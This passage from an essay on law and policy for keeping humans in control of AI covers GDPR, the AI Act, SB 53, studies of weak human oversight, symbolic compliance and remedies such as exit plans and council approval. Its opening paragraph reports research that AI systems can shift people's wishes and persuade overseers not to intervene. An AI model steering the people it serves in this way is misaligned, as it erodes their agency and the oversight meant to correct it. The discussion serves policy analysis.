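Rules that rely on a person's power to intervene are also of little use if the AI system has persuaded that person not to. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI system that faithfully serves people's wishes can also change those wishes, until people consider fewer and fewer options. In their simulations, this happened even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences, though simulated people are easier to sway than real ones, who have friends and habits.

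| Rule | Trigger | Lost agency that falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision about a person, "based solely on automated processing" | A caseworker really decides, but only as the software taught her |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system on the high-risk list | Armies and intelligence agencies; an office that can overrule the system but not do without it |
| EU code of practice | People cannot "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | People could shut the model down but cannot afford to |
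| California's SB 53 | Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from "a single incident" | Any loss that builds up over years |

SB 53 also excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", so it would probably not cover a use of AI that the Defense Department's lawyers had approved, however much control people lost as a result.

### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Articles 14 and 22 both assume that a person with the power to overrule an algorithm will use it when the algorithm is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that make this assumption. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, and others require that officials keep their discretion or have meaningful input. Green concluded from research on people who work with algorithms that most cannot provide the oversight these policies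 require. Green's larger objection was that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because a government can point to the human who is supposed to catch the errors.

From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Even if the software was usually right, it seems unlikely to have judged people's chances of finding work correctly 99 times in a hundred.

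Newer experiments are mostly discouraging too. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed the advice as readily when the system discriminated as when it was fair.

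Two other findings point the other way. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) covers child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, while a technical fault was giving them some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong.

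The Allegheny staff may have done better because they could compare the score with the details of each call. If so, oversight depends on having a way to judge the case independently of the score, which a caseworker who sees a claim only through the vendor's screen does not have.

Overseers can also get worse at the job. A 2025 study looked at four Polish endoscopy centres where doctors had begun using AI to help them find precancerous growths in the colon. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. But Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of loss, and an inspector who checked only that doctors could overrule the AI would miss it.

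### Compliance on paper

Even a well-designed duty may change little if an organisation can satisfy it with paperwork. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this problem, called *symbolic compliance*, in American employers' response to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, some effective and others mostly for show. Judges then began to treat the existence of these procedures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Edelman and colleagues traced this trend through about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999.

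Ari Waldman, a law professor, found something similar in how technology companies responded to privacy law. His *Industry Unbound* (2021) describes how privacy assessments became forms to fill in, often far from the engineers designing the product. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues rely on this work in *Against AI Half Measures* (2025) when they warn that AI audits and assessments will turn into "a managerial box-checking exercise".

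The benefits office could comply with Article 14 on paper by appointing an oversight officer, running a half-day course on over-reliance and adding a box to the screen that reads "I have reviewed this decision". An auditor would find everything in order, even though the caseworker would still have a hundred files a day.

This outcome isn't inevitable. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared the diversity measures of 708 American workplaces. Training did little to bring more women and Black people into management, while making particular staff responsible for results did much more. Courts can also reject human review that is only a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the dismissals, but the court found their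 involvement little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. A similar case about the benefits office would depend on evidence of how often caseworkers overruled the software and how long they spent on each file. A regulator could ask for those figures without waiting for a lawsuit.

### Improving a system or refusing it

Other critics think the whole approach starts too late. *The Developing Law of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) observes that lawmakers in several countries have chosen *risk regulation*, which accepts some risk in return for a technology's benefits and tries to reduce the harm. This suits AI in many ways because, as Smuha also argued, AI's harms resemble pollution. But it also means "opting in" to the technology. Regulators ask developers to examine their data, assess the impact and fix what they can, and they rarely ask whether anyone should use the system at all. Kaminski calls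 this habit "techno-correctionist", a term borrowed from the law professor Jessica Eaglin.

Hartzog and colleagues make the same complaint about transparency, bias reduction, ethical principles and individual control over data. They consider each worthwhile but call them half measures when lawmakers stop there. On bias, they argue that a facial recognition system that works equally well on every face is fairer but also better at tracking everyone, so "accurate AI systems are, if anything, more dangerous". Similarly, if a court found that the welfare software no longer discriminates, the city would have one less reason to hesitate before using it for more tasks.

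Neither criticism fits the EU perfectly. The AI Act has always banned some practices outright, such as social scoring and AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, and the ban on intimate images shows that lawmakers can add to the list. Kaminski also accepts that good risk regulation can include precaution and liability. But most people would recognise every banned practice as an abuse. No European law requires a city to decide, as a separate question, whether to hand benefit claims to software that works well.

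A practical reason for this is that regulators can check an error rate, but nobody has expert knowledge of whether a society should keep a task in human hands. People can therefore reasonably argue that an elected council should decide. Hartzog and colleagues might agree, because they want lawmakers to stop treating AI as inevitable, but they would add that the council needs to know it can refuse AI.

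### What a legal definition makes possible

Defenders of legal framing can reply that these rules have been useful even where they are narrow. Article 22 gave Uber's drivers a legal basis for their complaint about dismissal by machine, and the Court of Justice could extend the article to credit scores because it already existed. A narrower legal point had a larger effect in Poland, where the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government had needed a statute to set out which data the job centres' software used. The government abandoned the system the next year, and no Polish court had to decide whether software should sort the unemployed.

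A definition also determines what an official must do. Under SB 53, a California agency must receive reports when loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury. Before 2026, no American state had an official with that job. Campaigners can also quote the definition and argue that it should cover more.

By late 2026, politicians were openly debating human control of AI. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw AI that is superintelligent or has certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law, and Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.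 On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use.

Both initiatives count against the strongest version of the critics' claim, because neither politician is asking whether a particular use is lawful. The bill even addresses whether anyone should build the technology, a question Kaminski and Hartzog find missing from existing law. It is much less clear that earlier legal definitions led to either initiative, since rapid progress in AI would probably have raised the subject anyway.

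Neither initiative would necessarily cover the benefits office, either. A ban on superintelligence also needs a trigger, and Reason objects that the listed traits describe systems people already use. If Congress set a higher threshold, the gradual scenario could happen without ever reaching it. The compact is still a proposal, and the Geneva talks have shown that "meaningful human control" can become "control and human judgment" when every country has to agree.

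### Rules aimed at dependence and power

Some existing laws deal with the structural question without mentioning AI or agency. Since January 2025 the EU has required banks and other financial firms to keep exit strategies for the outside technology services that their critical functions depend on, so that they can leave a supplier without disrupting their business. American airline pilots must practise flying by hand, partly because regulators worried that autopilots were eroding the skill. A council member drafting a clause could copy either idea, by requiring the city to show each year that it could leave its vendor or by requiring caseworkers to assess some claims without the software.

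The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to switch providers. They can't be required to give more than two months' notice, and from January 2027 the old provider may not charge them for the move. The Act's requirements are weaker for services that are largely custom-built, as welfare software may well be. Switching vendors also would not bring back the retired caseworkers, so the city could still be unable to manage without a vendor.

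Rules like these also address part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument about competition. A bank that pays for an exit plan is at a disadvantage if its rivals do not. Requiring every bank to have one removes that disadvantage, but only within the regulator's territory, and governments that compete over armies and industries have no common regulator.

Competition law addresses the power of the supplier. American antitrust law generally requires proof of misconduct, as the Google search case did. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 instead imposes duties on "gatekeeper" platforms largely because of their size and reach, including a duty to let users move their data elsewhere. The Act covers cloud computing and virtual assistants but has no category for AI models as such. More suppliers would give the city more choice but would not stop it from delegating the decisions, and cheaper software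 might encourage it to delegate more.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process, to preserve the state's reasons to care about its citizens. It argues that governments must pass the tax before most of their revenue comes from AI and they stop needing voters' support. Acting early is sensible, but a token tax would itself make the state depend on AI for revenue, the condition the paper warns against, unless the law also tied the money to citizens in some way. The paper also wrongly says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Such states can be generous to their citizens without giving them much say in government.

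Legislative consent is the most direct tool. Green proposes that before an agency can use an algorithm, it should have to justify publicly why the algorithm suits the task, show evidence that any human oversight will work, and get approval from elected representatives or the public. This would put the burden of proof on the city and make the council vote on whether to use the algorithm, which the contract currently settles by default. More than a dozen American cities already have a similar rule for police surveillance technology, based on a model the ACLU has promoted since 2016. Oakland's council, for example, must approve new equipment and the policy for its use, with advice from a privacy commission.

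City councils vote on police surveillance technology before the purchase, when refusing is easy. These votes work less well for software that changes after approval, as AI models often do with each update, so a city would need to vote again from time to time. Councils may also approve nearly everything the police request. In 2019 San Francisco adopted a rule requiring such consent and banned city agencies from using facial recognition. In March 2024 its voters passed a measure that lets the police use new surveillance technology for a year before the city's supervisors approve a policy for it.
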